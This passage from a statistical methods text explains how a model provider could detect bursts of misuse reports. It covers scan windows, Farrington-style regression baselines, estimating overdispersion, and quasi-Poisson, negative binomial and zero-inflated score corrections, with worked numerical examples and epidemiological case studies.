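Once every incident has a cell, the provider has to choose which cells to test together. If the categories form a hierarchy, it can use a method from drug safety. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced a scan whose windows are the branches of a classification tree. In medicine, a leaf (the smallest category) might be paralytic ileus, a form of bowel paralysis, and one of the largest branches is all diseases of the digestive system. The scan tests both and every branch in between, so nobody has to guess in advance how broad an excess will be.

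The example's 50 cells could be the leaves of a tree, with five harm categories above them and all misuse at the top. This gives 56 windows, including one for fraud in all ten languages, but no window for Spanish across all five categories. Russo, Hahn and colleagues (2026) note in *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes* that a leaf can belong to more than one branch. Adding a branch for each language brings the total to 66 windows, still far fewer than the 200 in the original example.

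The score and the simulation are the same as before, but the windows are branches. Russo, Hahn and colleagues compare every branch's score with the largest score from each simulated dataset, so several branches can be significant at once. If fraud in Spanish rises sharply, the scan may also flag the broader branches for fraud, Spanish and all misuse.

They prove that, with this procedure, the chance of flagging any branch without a real change stays below the chosen level, such as 5%. The proof assumes that a branch is normal only if all its leaves are. This assumption fails when a rise in one leaf exactly offsets a fall in another, which they consider unlikely for many diseases. Such offsets may be more common in misuse data, where an updated classifier can move reports from one category to another. Shared swings would also undermine the guarantee, as they would in any other Poisson scan.

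Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies of tree-based scans in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*. Sixteen applied the scans to vaccines and ten to drugs, and none of the uses they list involves AI misuse. One study they describe found that small samples could cause extra false alarms when a category had a background count of zero.

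When the expected count is very small, the score depends heavily on its exact value. One report scores 3.6 if the expected count is 0.01 and 8.2 if it is 0.0001, but a few months of data cannot distinguish between those two rates. Merging reports makes empty cells more common, and more than half of the months in the autonomous-vehicle series had no incidents. A provider can combine rare categories until each has a reasonable expected count, or set a minimum expected count.

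### Windows from similar prompts

A tree cannot easily join cells on distant branches. If a campaign uses the same face-swapping tool for fraud and for sexual images, its reports fall into two categories that may meet only at the top of the tree. Prompt embeddings are another way to find neighbours.

The provider could embed several months of past prompts and cluster them into, say, 50 cells, each with a fixed centre. Every new prompt would go into the cell with the nearest centre. Each cell would form a window alone, then with its nearest neighbour, then with its two nearest, and so on up to ten cells, which makes at most 500 windows. This is like drawing ever wider circles around each district on a map, with similarity of meaning in place of distance.

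An experiment with news reports gives some idea of what such clusters contain. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) clustered the AI Incident Database's reports by their embeddings and found broad topics, such as self-driving cars. Clusters this broad can't be used to merge reports of one incident, but they could work as windows. The clusters also depend on the embedding model. A model that separates texts mainly by language would put a Vietnamese scam and its Portuguese copy far apart. Replacing the model would change every distance, so the provider would have to sort its past prompts again.

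### Windows in time

Each group of cells also needs a range of days, or window. If windows must end today and last at most seven days, each group has seven possible windows instead of the 28 possible runs of consecutive days within the week.

Longer windows help detect modest rises that persist. If fraud incidents rise by 60%, from 20 a day to 32, one day scores 3.0, well short of the 6.1 needed with 200 windows. Three such days together score 9.1. Testing every length from one to seven days increases the number of windows to 1,400 and the required score to about 7.9, so the scan would typically raise an alarm on the third day. This assumes that days are independent. The required score would be higher if busy days tend to follow one another.

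Vaccine researchers often search categories and periods together, because they rarely know when a side effect will appear. Of the 16 vaccine studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 11 used a version of the tree-based scan that searches both.

### Why the groups must come before the counts

The p-value is valid only if the provider chooses the groups without looking at the counts it will test. Suppose an analyst looks at the example's 50 cells on a day with no burst, when each count is Poisson with a mean of 4, and groups the ten highest. Those ten cells will contain about 70 reports on average, compared with 40 for ten cells chosen beforehand. The group's score would be about 9.2, with a one-window p-value near 0.00001. Even multiplied by 200, that p-value would look like strong evidence of a burst. The analyst has in effect searched all ten billion possible groups of ten cells but corrected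 for only 200.

Clustering today's prompts and then testing those clusters creates the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Clustering programs group prompts where they are dense, so the clusters tend to form around whatever is common that day.

The simpler of two valid approaches is to fix the groups using earlier data, as tree-based scans do. The tree stays the same in every simulated dataset, and only the search for the highest-scoring branch is repeated. The other approach is to form the groups from the day's data and rebuild them by the same procedure in every simulated dataset. If the analyst's simulation also picked the ten highest cells on each artificial day, scores around 9 would be common in the reference distribution, and the false evidence would disappear. For clusters of prompts, this means simulating whole days of prompts rather than only counts, for example by resampling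 prompts from a quiet period, and then clustering each artificial day separately.

Fixed groups can miss a new kind of misuse, because its prompts will be scattered among cells designed for older kinds. One remedy is to add a cell for prompts that are far from every existing centre. The provider can also redraw the groups every month, using only data up to the previous day, and then recount past data in the new cells before the next scan.

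## Setting the expected count and measuring the extra variance

The fraud example takes as given an expected count of 40 and a φ of 4, but a provider has to estimate both from its own records. Because φ measures how far counts stray from the expected count, a poor estimate of the expected count makes the estimate of φ too large.

### Past data or the rest of the day's reports

The expectation-based scan uses past data alone, so the expected number of fraud reports today is 40 however many other reports arrive. Kulldorff's scan conditions on today's total, N, and uses past data only to estimate each window's usual share of it. Fraud normally makes up a fifth of reports, so on a day with 224 reports the fraud window's expected count, B, is 44.8.

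Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, give the likelihood ratio for this scan. Its logarithm is

score = C ln(C/B) + (N − C) ln((N − C)/(N − B)) when C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise.

With 64 fraud reports and 160 others, the conditional score is 64 × ln(64/44.8) + 160 × ln(160/179.2) = 4.7. This is lower than the expectation-based score of 6.08 because the burst raised the day's total, which raised the expected count for its own window.

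If reports rise by 60% in all 50 cells, perhaps because someone has found a prompt that defeats the model's refusals on every subject, the total is 320. The fraud window again holds 64 reports, and its expected count is a fifth of 320, which is also 64. Its conditional score is therefore 0, as is every other window's. In the expectation-based scan, each ten-cell window scores 6.08, and a window covering the whole stream scores 30.4. Allévius and Höhle credit this objection to Tango and colleagues, who used a uniform rise as their example. The conditional score can also be low when the rise isn't uniform. If four-fifths of the stream is affected, a window covering exactly the affected cells scores 24.3 against past data but only 4.3 against the day's total.

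Because the conditional scan can't detect changes that affect the whole stream, harmless swings of that kind don't cause false alarms. In the expectation-based scan, a 20% swing gives the whole-stream window a score of 3.8.

A variant by Kulldorff and colleagues needs no separate baseline. It calculates a cell's expected count for a day by multiplying the day's total by the cell's total over the study period and dividing by the grand total. If Spanish fraud accounts for 120 of the last 6,000 reports, and 224 reports arrive today, the expected count is 224 × 120/6,000 ≈ 4.5. This is convenient for a new product with no usage data, but it has the same blind spot.

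Past data seem the better basis for a misuse detector, since a jailbreak that works everywhere is one of the things a provider most needs to find. Statisticians also dispute whether conditional scans suit daily monitoring. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *An expectation-based space-time scan statistic for ZIP-distributed data*, side with those who want every baseline estimated from earlier data believed to be free of outbreaks. This approach needs a good forecast, because today's data will not correct it.

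### A regression baseline for misuse reports

The simplest forecast is an average of the last 28 days. Neill adjusted this for the day of the week, using each day's share of reports over 12 weeks. To track fast seasonal changes, he also tried multiplying by the ratio of the whole region's 7-day average to its 28-day average. This second adjustment brings back some of the conditional scan's inability to detect region-wide rises. After a uniform 60% rise has lasted a week, the 28-day average is 1.15 times the earlier level and the ratio is 1.39, so the forecast is 1.6 times the earlier level and includes the whole rise.

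Regression handles more causes at once. A baseline for misuse reports could be

log(expected count) = log(usage) + a + day-of-week effect + b × day number + release effect + classifier effect + c × news attention.

Terms added on the log scale multiply the expected count. Suppose there are 4 fraud reports per million conversations on a normal weekday, the Sunday rate is 0.7 times the weekday rate, and a new classifier flags 25% more. The expected count for a Sunday with 12 million conversations is then 12 × 4 × 0.7 × 1.25 = 42.

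Most of the method here comes from the Farrington algorithm, which many European health agencies use on weekly counts. It fits a Poisson regression with the variance multiplied by a factor φ, and raises an alarm when the latest count exceeds an upper limit. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily version that the UK Health Security Agency ran for 316 local authorities during the COVID-19 epidemic. It fitted a trend and day-of-week effects to 42 days of data, ending 15 days before the present.

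The usage term is an offset, meaning that its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the usage always doubles the expected count. This caused a problem in the English system, which used the number of people tested as its offset. In March 2021 secondary schools reopened with regular testing of pupils. The number of tests rose sharply, mostly with negative results, and expected cases rose too. About a week later testing fell back, expected cases fell, and many more areas received a red rating although nothing in the case numbers justified it. Simms and colleagues removed the offset.

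A provider would have the same problem if it gave free accounts to a million students who rarely misuse the model. It could use separate offsets for different kinds of account, or let the regression estimate the coefficient instead of fixing it at 1.

Markers are model terms that apply only during a known period. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, use them in a model of reported cases of campylobacter, a gut infection, in Germany. In 2011 an outbreak of a dangerous *E. coli* strain led doctors to test more patients for all gut infections, and reported campylobacter cases rose, probably without any rise in the disease. Adjusting for the number of tests would have been the natural correction, but Germany recorded only positive results, so the model uses a marker for the ten weeks of heightened awareness. It also has markers for the Christmas and New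 Year weeks.

For AI incidents, Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" as a continuous measure of attention. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). Their offset was an index of stars on eight open-source deepfake projects on GitHub, in which each star lost half its weight every 24 months. This index is a rough proxy for use, which a provider can measure by counting its own conversations.

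News attention is the riskiest term to include, because if journalists report on a fraud wave while it is under way, the term raises the expected count for fraud and hides the wave. It is safer to use attention measured before the period under test, or to leave the term out and treat news as a possible explanation after an alarm. The size of a release effect has to be estimated from earlier releases, because a marker that switches on for the first time today can fit today's count perfectly, whatever that count is.

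Fifty separate regressions, each on a cell with 4 reports a day, would give noisy forecasts. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine, 2023) fits one model to sick leave at many companies, with a random effect for each site. A provider could similarly estimate the Sunday effect once for the whole stream and let each cell keep its own level.

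### Reports that arrive late

Recent days look quiet if some of their reports have yet to arrive. Estimating the complete count is called nowcasting. As *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) explains, it differs from forecasting because the events have already happened. The chain-ladder method, which insurers use for late claims, uses past data to estimate what fraction of reports usually arrives within one day, two days and so on.

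Suppose half of all fraud reports arrive on the day of the misuse, and today's window has 32 reports against an expected final count of 40. Multiplying the expected count by 0.5 compares 32 with 20 and gives a score of 3.04, based only on reports the provider has received. Dividing the 32 by 0.5 instead compares 64 with 40 and gives a score of 6.08, although half of those 64 reports have not been received. Dividing a Poisson count by 0.5 also doubles its φ, because the variance grows fourfold and the mean twofold. In the deepfake series, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the most recent month by a factor of up to 5, which would give a Poisson count a φ of up to 5. That does little harm in a study of 103 months, but a daily detector examines the most recent days, which need the largest corrections.

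The fractions differ between sources. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) found that delays in a database of armed conflicts varied substantially between countries, and a provider should expect delays to differ between police referrals and classifier flags too. Simms and colleagues did not correct their counts for delays, but left out the current and previous day and labelled the last four days as uncertain, since about 90% of cases had arrived by the fourth day. Leaving out two days of misuse reports would delay every alarm by two days. Counting each incident on the day of its first report avoids most of the problem with reporting delays.

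### Estimating φ

With a forecast for every day of a quiet period, φ is easy to calculate. For each day, square the difference between the observed and the expected count and divide by the expected count. A day with 52 reports against an expected 40 contributes 144/40 = 3.6. The sum over all days is the Pearson statistic, and *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) uses the standard estimate for surveillance data:

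φ = Pearson statistic / (number of days − number of fitted coefficients).

The denominator is the degrees of freedom. Every standard error in the regression also grows by a factor of √φ. With a φ of 4, the standard errors are twice those from an ordinary Poisson regression, so an apparently clear news effect may be noise.

The estimate of φ is also uncertain. *Detecting differentially methylated regions in bisulfite sequencing data using quasi-binomial mixed models* (2021), a genetics paper on the same problem, treats a refined version of the estimate as φ times a chi-square variable divided by its degrees of freedom. Its relative standard error is then √(2/degrees of freedom), which is 14% at 99 degrees of freedom and 32% at 20. At 99 degrees of freedom, an estimate of 4 would have a 95% interval from 3.1 to 5.4.

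These figures are optimistic for misuse reports. If counts on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.5, the 14% becomes about 18%. Rare large batches are a bigger problem. In the stream where one incident in a thousand produces 200 reports, φ is about 22 instead of 4. If a window has 20 incidents a day, 100 days should include two of these large incidents on average, but there is a 14% chance that they include none. The provider would then estimate φ at about 4 and have no sign that the estimate was too low.

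Another problem is that a single report can add a lot to the Pearson statistic when the expected count is small. In a cell with an expected count of 0.05, one report contributes 0.95²/0.05 ≈ 18. *Estimating Abundance from Counts in Large Data Sets of Irregularly-Spaced Plots* (2014), a paper on animal counts, shows how widely these contributions vary where expected counts are low. One of its estimators takes a trimmed mean over only the places with the highest expected counts.

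A detector also needs the φ of its forecasts, which is larger than the φ of a curve fitted to the same days. The English COVID-19 system had a typical error of 39.7 cases when forecasting one day past the end of its baseline and 102.8 cases at 14 days, with a mean of 216 cases a day. Squaring these errors and dividing by the mean gives a φ of roughly 7 at one day and 49 at 14 days. These values are only a guide because they mix large and small areas. The provider should therefore replay its past data, forecast each day using only the data available at the time, and calculate φ from the errors.

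Very short baselines make these problems worse. EARS, an early-warning method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimates both the mean and the standard deviation from the last seven observations. Its limit of three standard deviations should give a false alarm 0.13% of the time. Allévius and Höhle calculate that the true rate is 1.55% even for normally distributed data, because seven values are too few to estimate either quantity precisely.

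### How φ changes with window size

A scan tests windows of many sizes, and φ can vary with window size. The provider should therefore estimate φ separately for single cells, groups of ten cells and the whole stream, and for totals over one day, one week and four weeks. How φ changes with window size also helps to identify the cause of the extra variance. The table gives φ for the example stream, with 4 expected reports per cell per day, under five possible causes.

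| Cause of the extra variance | 1 cell, 1 day | 10 cells, 1 day | 50 cells, 1 day | 10 cells, 7 days | 10 cells, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches that stay in one cell and one day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Batches scattered over a category's ten languages | 1.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared 20% swings, independent each day | 1.2 | 2.6 | 9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Shared 20% swings, correlation 0.5 between days | 1.2 | 2.6 | 9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
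| Copying within a cell, half of events copies, two-day delay | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

A flat curve suggests batches. A curve that keeps climbing as cells are added suggests shared swings, and one that climbs as days are added suggests correlation between days. Scattered batches can also make the curve climb at first, but it levels off once the window is wide enough to hold a whole batch.

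Real streams will have several causes of extra variance at once. If a stream has both batches and independent daily swings, φ = a + s²μ, where a is the φ due to batches alone, s is the standard deviation of the swings and μ is the expected count. Suppose φ is 4.2 for single cells, 5.6 for ten cells and 12 for the whole stream. If a straight line through these values, plotted against μ, has an intercept of 4 and a slope of 0.04, then the batches alone give a φ of 4 and the swings have a standard deviation of 20%.

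A provider can also check for correlation between days by shuffling them (within each weekday, if the forecast isn't perfect) and recalculating φ for weekly totals, since any drop in φ is due to that correlation. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) measured the variance-to-mean ratio of market data from the US exchange operator CME before and after shuffling. Before shuffling, the ratio rose from 52 in windows of a tenth of a second to about 1,000 in windows of a minute. After shuffling, which destroys any dependence on order, it stayed at about 17 for all window lengths.

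The estimates of φ are least certain for the longest windows. A hundred days contain only 14 separate weeks and three separate four-week periods, so even the weekly φ has an error of about 39%. Three years of data would reduce the weekly error to 11%, if the stream stayed comparable for that long.

### What AI incident data show

Abraham and colleagues give dispersion figures for two monthly series from the AI Incident Database. Vehicle incidents have a mean of 0.62 a month and a variance of 0.75, so φ is 1.2. With 128 months of data, the standard error is about 0.13, so φ is within two standard errors of 1, the value for a Poisson series. A negative binomial model fitted barely better, and they conclude that a Poisson process describes the series well.

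Elsewhere the same paper gives a variance of 12 to 14 times the mean, which appears to come from an earlier analysis by report date. If that analysis counted reports rather than incidents, the figure is about what one would expect, because batches averaging 7.5 reports with a standard deviation of 6 or 7 give a φ of 12 to 14. The drop to 1.2 would then be the best evidence so far, on AI data, that counting incidents removes most of the extra variance.

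The φ of 1.2 is weak evidence about larger streams, because with so few incidents a month, even large swings in the rate add little to φ. If all the extra variance came from such swings, s² would be (0.75 − 0.62)/0.62² = 0.34, a standard deviation of 58%. Part of this is a slow upward trend, which a baseline would remove. But with swings of that size, a window with 40 expected incidents would have a φ of 14.5.

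The deepfake series is clearly not Poisson. After allowing for the GitHub index, search interest and a curved trend, the Pearson statistic was 185.2 on 99 degrees of freedom, a ratio of about 1.9 (the paper gives 1.85). For a Poisson series the ratio would be 1, give or take 0.14. Abraham and colleagues attribute the extra variance to single cases that attract enormous attention, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024.

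They then fitted a negative binomial model, whose variance is μ + αμ². This is the formula for shared swings, with α in place of s². With α set to 1.5, the Pearson ratio fell to 0.48. A correct model would have a ratio near 1, so this model's variance is about twice that of the data. When they searched values of α from 0.5 to 2.5, the likelihood was highest at 0.5, where the data were about 200,000 times as probable as at 1.5. Since 0.5 was the edge of the search, the best value may be lower. A rough calculation from the Poisson ratio gives 0.3.

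Abraham and colleagues write that they chose α = 1.5 because values below 1 give Pearson ratios near zero and leave residuals too smooth for the changepoint method that follows. This seems inconsistent with the formula, since a smaller α means a smaller assumed variance, which should raise the ratio towards the Poisson model's 1.85. The choice made little difference in their study, which found the same break between a quiet and an active period at every α from 0.5 to 2.

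The value of α would matter a great deal in a detector. Deepfake incidents have averaged 6.5 a month since March 2022. For a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month with that expected count, the alarm threshold is 14 incidents under a Poisson model, 25 under a negative binomial with α = 0.5, and about 40 under one with α = 1.5. With the last setting, incidents would have to rise sixfold to trigger an alarm. The effect is greater in windows with higher expected counts. In the fraud window, α = 1.5 means a φ of 61, and 64 reports would be only half a standard deviation above the expected 40. A provider should estimate α from its own daily stream and choose the value that makes the alarm threshold accurate, rather than one chosen to suit another method.

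### Past bursts in the baseline

All these estimates assume a quiet period, but past data usually contain bursts, including some that nobody noticed. Suppose the fraud window's 28-day baseline includes one week at 100 reports a day. The average rises from 40 to 55, but the variance rises far more because the baseline now mixes two levels, so φ goes from 4 to about 16.

If fraud then returns to 100 reports a day, the count would be 4.7 standard deviations above the mean with a clean baseline but 1.5 with the contaminated one. The change in φ has the larger effect, since the higher average alone would have left the count 3 standard deviations above the mean. A provider that had just faced a serious campaign would have little chance of detecting a second one of the same size.

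Salmon and colleagues show this happening with *Salmonella* Newport in Germany. After a 2011 outbreak from contaminated sprouts, the alarm limit of the EARS method, which uses a seven-week baseline, rose so high that a smaller outbreak would have gone unseen. The deepfake study has a mild case of the same problem, because its reference period ran to the end of 2022, ten months past the start of the rise according to its own changepoint method. Abraham and colleagues report that leaving those months out moves the baseline by about 0.12 standard deviations and changes none of their conclusions.

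Missing data, by contrast, lower the baseline. If logging fails on 10% of days and those days are recorded as zero, the average drops from 40 to 36. The formula for counts with excess zeros then gives a φ of 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5, even if the stream is otherwise Poisson. Those days should be marked as missing.

A slow burst can also raise its own baseline as it grows. To limit this, the improved Farrington algorithm leaves out the most recent 26 weeks, and the English daily system left out 14 days. Forecasting across the gap is less accurate, and the loss of accuracy was considerable in the English data.

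Trimming is the crudest way to clean a baseline. Dropping the highest 5% of days removes short bursts, but also ordinary busy days. In clean, roughly normal data with a φ of 4, it lowers the estimate of φ to about 3.4, so the detector will raise too many false alarms unless the provider corrects for this.

The Farrington algorithm keeps every observation but reduces the weight of suspicious ones. It fits the regression once and calculates a standardised residual for each past count. If the residual is above a limit, the count gets a weight of one over the residual squared, and the algorithm fits the regression again. About one in six ordinary counts exceeds the original limit of 1. Salmon and colleagues explain that later users raised the limit to about 2.6 because the reweighting also shrinks the variance.

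This works well for isolated spikes. A single day at 100 in the 28-day baseline has a residual of about 2.9 and keeps only 12% of its weight. It fails for the week-long burst because seven such days raise the average and φ. Each day's residual is then only about 1.4, below the limit, so all seven keep their full weight.

A scan can find a bad week that the day-by-day check misses. The bad week had 700 reports, compared with 385 expected from the contaminated baseline. That difference is 4 standard deviations, even with a φ of 16. So the provider can scan its past data, remove the windows that stand out, refit the baseline, and repeat until nothing stands out. It should treat the removed days as missing, because filling them in with expected counts would make φ too small.

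The procedure can also remove too many windows. Every removal lowers φ, which makes more windows stand out, and after enough rounds the baseline contains only unusually calm days. A strict threshold for removal helps, as does keeping any window that reviewers investigated and found harmless. The provider also needs a rule for lasting rises. If fraud reports settle at 60 a day, a baseline that excludes those days will stay at 40 and trigger an alarm every morning, so the provider must treat the new level as normal after a fixed time, perhaps a month.

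## Correcting the score

A provider with an expected count and an estimate of φ can correct the score directly. It can replace the Poisson assumption in several ways, and the right one depends on what causes the extra variance.

### Dividing by φ for batches

The simplest correction is the quasi-Poisson scan of Zhang and colleagues. A quasi-Poisson model doesn't specify a full probability distribution. It states only that a count with mean m has variance φm. For a count y, the slope of the log-likelihood is then the gap between count and mean divided by the variance, or (y − m)/(φm). Adding up this slope as the mean rises from μ to qμ gives (y ln q − (q − 1)μ)/φ. Summing over the cells of a window gives the Poisson log-likelihood ratio divided by φ. The best value of q is still C/B, so

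corrected score = [C ln(C/B) − (C − B)]/φ when C is greater than B, and 0 otherwise.

With a φ of 4, the fraud window's score falls from 6.08 to 1.52. The one-window p-value is again about 0.04, far too high for an alarm. A window with 16 reports against an expected 10 also had a Poisson score of 1.52, because dividing both counts by 4 divides the score by 4. The 64 fraud reports therefore carry about as much evidence as 16 independent ones.

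The provider must divide only the real day's score by the correction factor. If the scores of the simulated Poisson days are also divided by it, the factor cancels and the p-value does not change.

This correction suits batches that stay within one cell and one day, because φ is then the same for every window. Dividing every score by 4 makes alarms rarer but leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If batches scatter over a category's ten languages, φ is 1.3 for a single cell and 4 for the category, so each window needs its own divisor. Suppose that on the day of the 64 fraud reports, one unrelated cell has 12 reports instead of the expected 4. Its Poisson score is 5.18, below the fraud window's 6.08. After correction, the single cell's score is 3.99 and the fraud window's is 1.52, so the scan returns the single cell.

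Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the quasi-Poisson test substantially reduced false alarms. They recommend caution about any cluster that the Poisson test detects but the quasi-Poisson test does not, such as the secondary cluster in the Jiangxi data.

Correcting for overdispersion can change a cluster's score and p-value substantially. In *Detecção de clusters espacias e espaço-temporais em modelos com excesso de zeros*, Pinto (2015) scanned new leprosy cases among children under 15 in the 62 municipalities of Amazonas state, Brazil. For 2008 and 2009 together, the Poisson scan found a cluster of five municipalities with a score of 12.5 and a p-value of 0.001. She estimated φ at about 2.3, and dividing the score by that would give 5.4. The overdispersed scan she used, which estimates φ once with the cluster and once without it, gave the same municipalities a score of 5.9 and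 a p-value of 0.12.

In 2010, six municipalities had 30 cases, compared with about 9 at the statewide rate. The correction lowered this cluster's score from 16.8 to 7.7, but the cluster remained significant, with a p-value of 0.034.

Before dividing the score by a large φ, a provider should check whether a few users account for most of it. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Crowdsourced Data to Detect Established Tick Populations*, 1,789 users sent an average of 1.49 photographs each, with a standard deviation of 7.38. The batch formula, E[K²]/E[K], gives a φ of 38. Most of that comes from two users, who sent 137 and 264 photographs. Without them, φ drops to 5.7. In a window where 40 reports are expected, an alarm would need about 240 reports with the two users included and about 100 without them. The study excluded both users before counting submissions by municipality.

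An alternative is to model the batches directly. Rosychuk (2015) introduced a scan for health events that can recur in the same person. It uses a compound Poisson model, in which both the number of people and the number of events per person are random. Such a model can use the whole distribution of batch sizes, whereas φ reduces it to one number. That should help most when a few batches are very large, because the normal approximation behind the quasi-Poisson p-value is least accurate then.

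### Giving busy cells less weight

Dividing by φ is less suitable when each cell's rate varies independently. For example, a scandal in the Polish press may raise only Polish reports. A negative binomial model describes counts whose rates vary in this way. Its variance is μ + αμ², where α is the square of the rate's relative standard deviation, so φ is higher in cells with higher expected counts.

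For a negative binomial window, the likelihood ratio has no simple formula because the best q depends on how the reports fall among the cells. A score test avoids the search for q. (Here "score" has its standard statistical meaning, the slope of a log-likelihood.) It measures how quickly the fit improves as q starts to rise above 1. Leaving out terms that do not involve q, the log-likelihood of a cell with count y and expected count μ is

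y ln q − (y + 1/α) ln(1 + αqμ).

Its slope is y/q − (1 + αy)μ/(1 + αqμ). At q = 1, this simplifies to

(y − μ)/(1 + αμ).

Each cell's excess is therefore divided by 1 + αμ, which is the cell's own φ. The variance of the excess is μ(1 + αμ), so after the division it is μ/(1 + αμ). Adding up the cells and dividing by the standard deviation of the total gives the test statistic:

z = Σ[(y − μ)/(1 + αμ)] / √Σ[μ/(1 + αμ)].

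Suppose α is 0.1 and a window has one busy cell with 36 expected reports and four quiet cells with 1 expected report each. The busy cell's divisor is 4.6, and each quiet cell's is 1.1. The denominator of z is √(36/4.6 + 4/1.1) = 3.39.

Twelve extra reports in the busy cell contribute 12/4.6 = 2.6, so z is 0.77, which is unremarkable. If the 12 extra reports are instead in the quiet cells, three in each, they contribute 12/1.1 = 10.9, and z is 3.22. With 200 windows, the alarm threshold is a z of 3.48, which a thirteenth extra report in the quiet cells would reach. The quasi-Poisson score is the same on both days because it depends only on the totals, 52 reports against an expected 40.

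The information a cell contributes to a negative binomial test is limited, because μ/(1 + αμ) approaches 1/α as μ grows. With α at 0.1, a cell with 1,000 expected reports a day contributes no more information than a Poisson cell with 10. This is reasonable if the cell's rate really varies by about 32% from day to day. But if α is too high, the test will miss real bursts in the largest categories, which may be where most victims are.

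The choice between the two scores matters most for windows that mix busy and quiet cells, such as fraud in English together with fraud in nine smaller languages. If every cell has an expected count of 4 reports, as in the running example, every excess has the same divisor, so the weighting has no effect. A scan that also tests the four quiet cells as a separate window would find their burst with either score.

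The tick study's negative binomial scan found no significant cluster among Quebec's municipalities for ticks found on either people or animals. Yet submissions were concentrated in the south, where the ticks have been established longest, and high rates of ticks on people matched areas with a high risk of Lyme disease.

The correction may therefore have hidden a real pattern. The study had no separate quiet period and estimated overdispersion from the same counts it scanned, so a true concentration in the south could have raised the estimated variance, just as a past burst in a provider's baseline would.

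### Categories that are often empty

Some counts are zero because nothing could have been recorded. A product may not be available in a language, or a reporting form may be offline. Allévius and Höhle call these structural zeros, unlike sampling zeros, which occur by chance. They also describe a more misleading kind, in which doctors don't look for a disease because they don't know it is spreading. Misuse teams could produce the same kind of zero by filing a new type of scam under "other" until someone names it.

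Their model is the zero-inflated Poisson distribution. With probability p, a cell's count is forced to be zero. Otherwise, the count comes from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which may also give zero. The overall mean is (1 − p)μ, and φ is 1 + pμ. A burst multiplies μ by a factor q inside the window and does not change p.

If the provider knew which zeros were structural, it could leave those cells out and divide the observed count by the expected count of the rest. Since it does not know, Allévius and Höhle estimate q with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps, starting from q = 1:

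1. For each empty cell, calculate the probability that its zero is structural, δ = p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−qμ)). For any other cell, δ is 0.
2. Set q to the window's observed count divided by the sum of μ(1 − δ) over its cells, or to 1 if that ratio is lower.

The steps repeat until the likelihood barely changes. The window's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood at the final q to the likelihood at q = 1.

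In a made-up example, a window has five cells, each with μ = 4 and p = 0.1, and their counts are 7, 6, 0, 7 and 8 reports. At q = 1, the probability δ that the zero is structural is 86%, so the empty cell adds only 0.57 to the expected count instead of 4. The first estimate of q is therefore 28/16.57 = 1.69. A sampling zero is even less likely at that rate, so δ rises to 99% and q settles at 1.75, giving a score of 3.5. A Poisson scan that used the overall mean of 3.6 for every cell would estimate q at 1.56 and give a score of 2.4, because the zero from one broken reporting form would count as evidence against a burst.

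This model is useful for cells that normally hold several reports and then suddenly hold none. A category that is often empty may not need it, because a Poisson count with a mean of 0.5 is zero on 61% of days without any structural zeros. For the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, with a mean of 0.62 a month, a Poisson model predicts that 54% of months will be empty, and more than half were. When μ is small, an empty cell provides almost no evidence about why it is empty, so δ stays close to p.

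Allévius and Höhle tested their scan on simulated weekly counts at 100 random locations. They varied the Poisson mean from 1 to 10, the probability of a structural zero from 1% to 50%, and the outbreak's effect on the rate from no increase to a doubling. Each outbreak followed nine quiet weeks, lasted 11 weeks, and affected either 5 or 20 locations. They simulated 1,000 outbreaks for every combination and compared the results with those of the expectation-based Poisson scan and Kulldorff's scan.

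In one example, with μ = 5 and p = 0.15, the zero-inflated scan raised false alarms at almost exactly the intended rate at every significance level from 0.0001 to 0.1. The expectation-based Poisson scan raised slightly more, and Kulldorff's scan raised far more. Across the other settings, the false-alarm rate of Kulldorff's scan rose rapidly with the share of structural zeros, while that of the expectation-based Poisson scan was mostly below the intended rate.

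So the zero-inflated scan's advantage over a Poisson scan with a good baseline was modest for false alarms but clearer for locating the outbreak. As structural zeros became more common, both Poisson scans flagged locations more erratically, while the zero-inflated scan remained accurate. With almost no structural zeros, all three did equally well.

The same paper applies the scans to weekly infections with *Campylobacter coli* in German districts. A regression on data from 2011 to 2015, with terms for population, season and place, provided the baseline. The scans then searched 53,830 groups of up to ten districts in 2016. Kulldorff's scan had p-values below 0.0001 throughout the year. The two expectation-based scans mostly had p-values below 0.05 until week 31 and higher ones afterwards. No significant cluster matched an outbreak in news articles or epidemiological records.

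That is weak support for any of the three scans. The comparison is also uneven, because Allévius and Höhle judged the expectation-based scans against their own past values and Kulldorff's against simulated data, so the score may explain only part of the difference. In a separate check on a known outbreak in a single district in January 2013, both expectation-based scans included the district in their top cluster and Kulldorff's did not, and zero inflation again made no difference.

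### Excess zeros together with overdispersion

Allévius and Höhle note that real counts often vary too much for a Poisson model, even one that accounts for the extra zeros. *Spatial Scan Statistics for Models with Overdispersion and Inflated Zeros* (De Lima, Duczmal and colleagues, 2015) combines the two corrections. Its model forces some counts to zero and gives the rest a variance of φ times the mean.

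The simulations used the map of Amazonas, with 1,000 data sets for each setting. All the scans compared rates inside and outside a window. The table shows how often each scan reported a cluster when there was none. The intended rate of these false alarms was 5%.

| Structural zeros | φ of other counts | Poisson scan | Zero-inflated scan | Overdispersed scan | Combined scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
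| None | 1 | 3% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| None | 2 | 38% | 61% | 7% | 10% |
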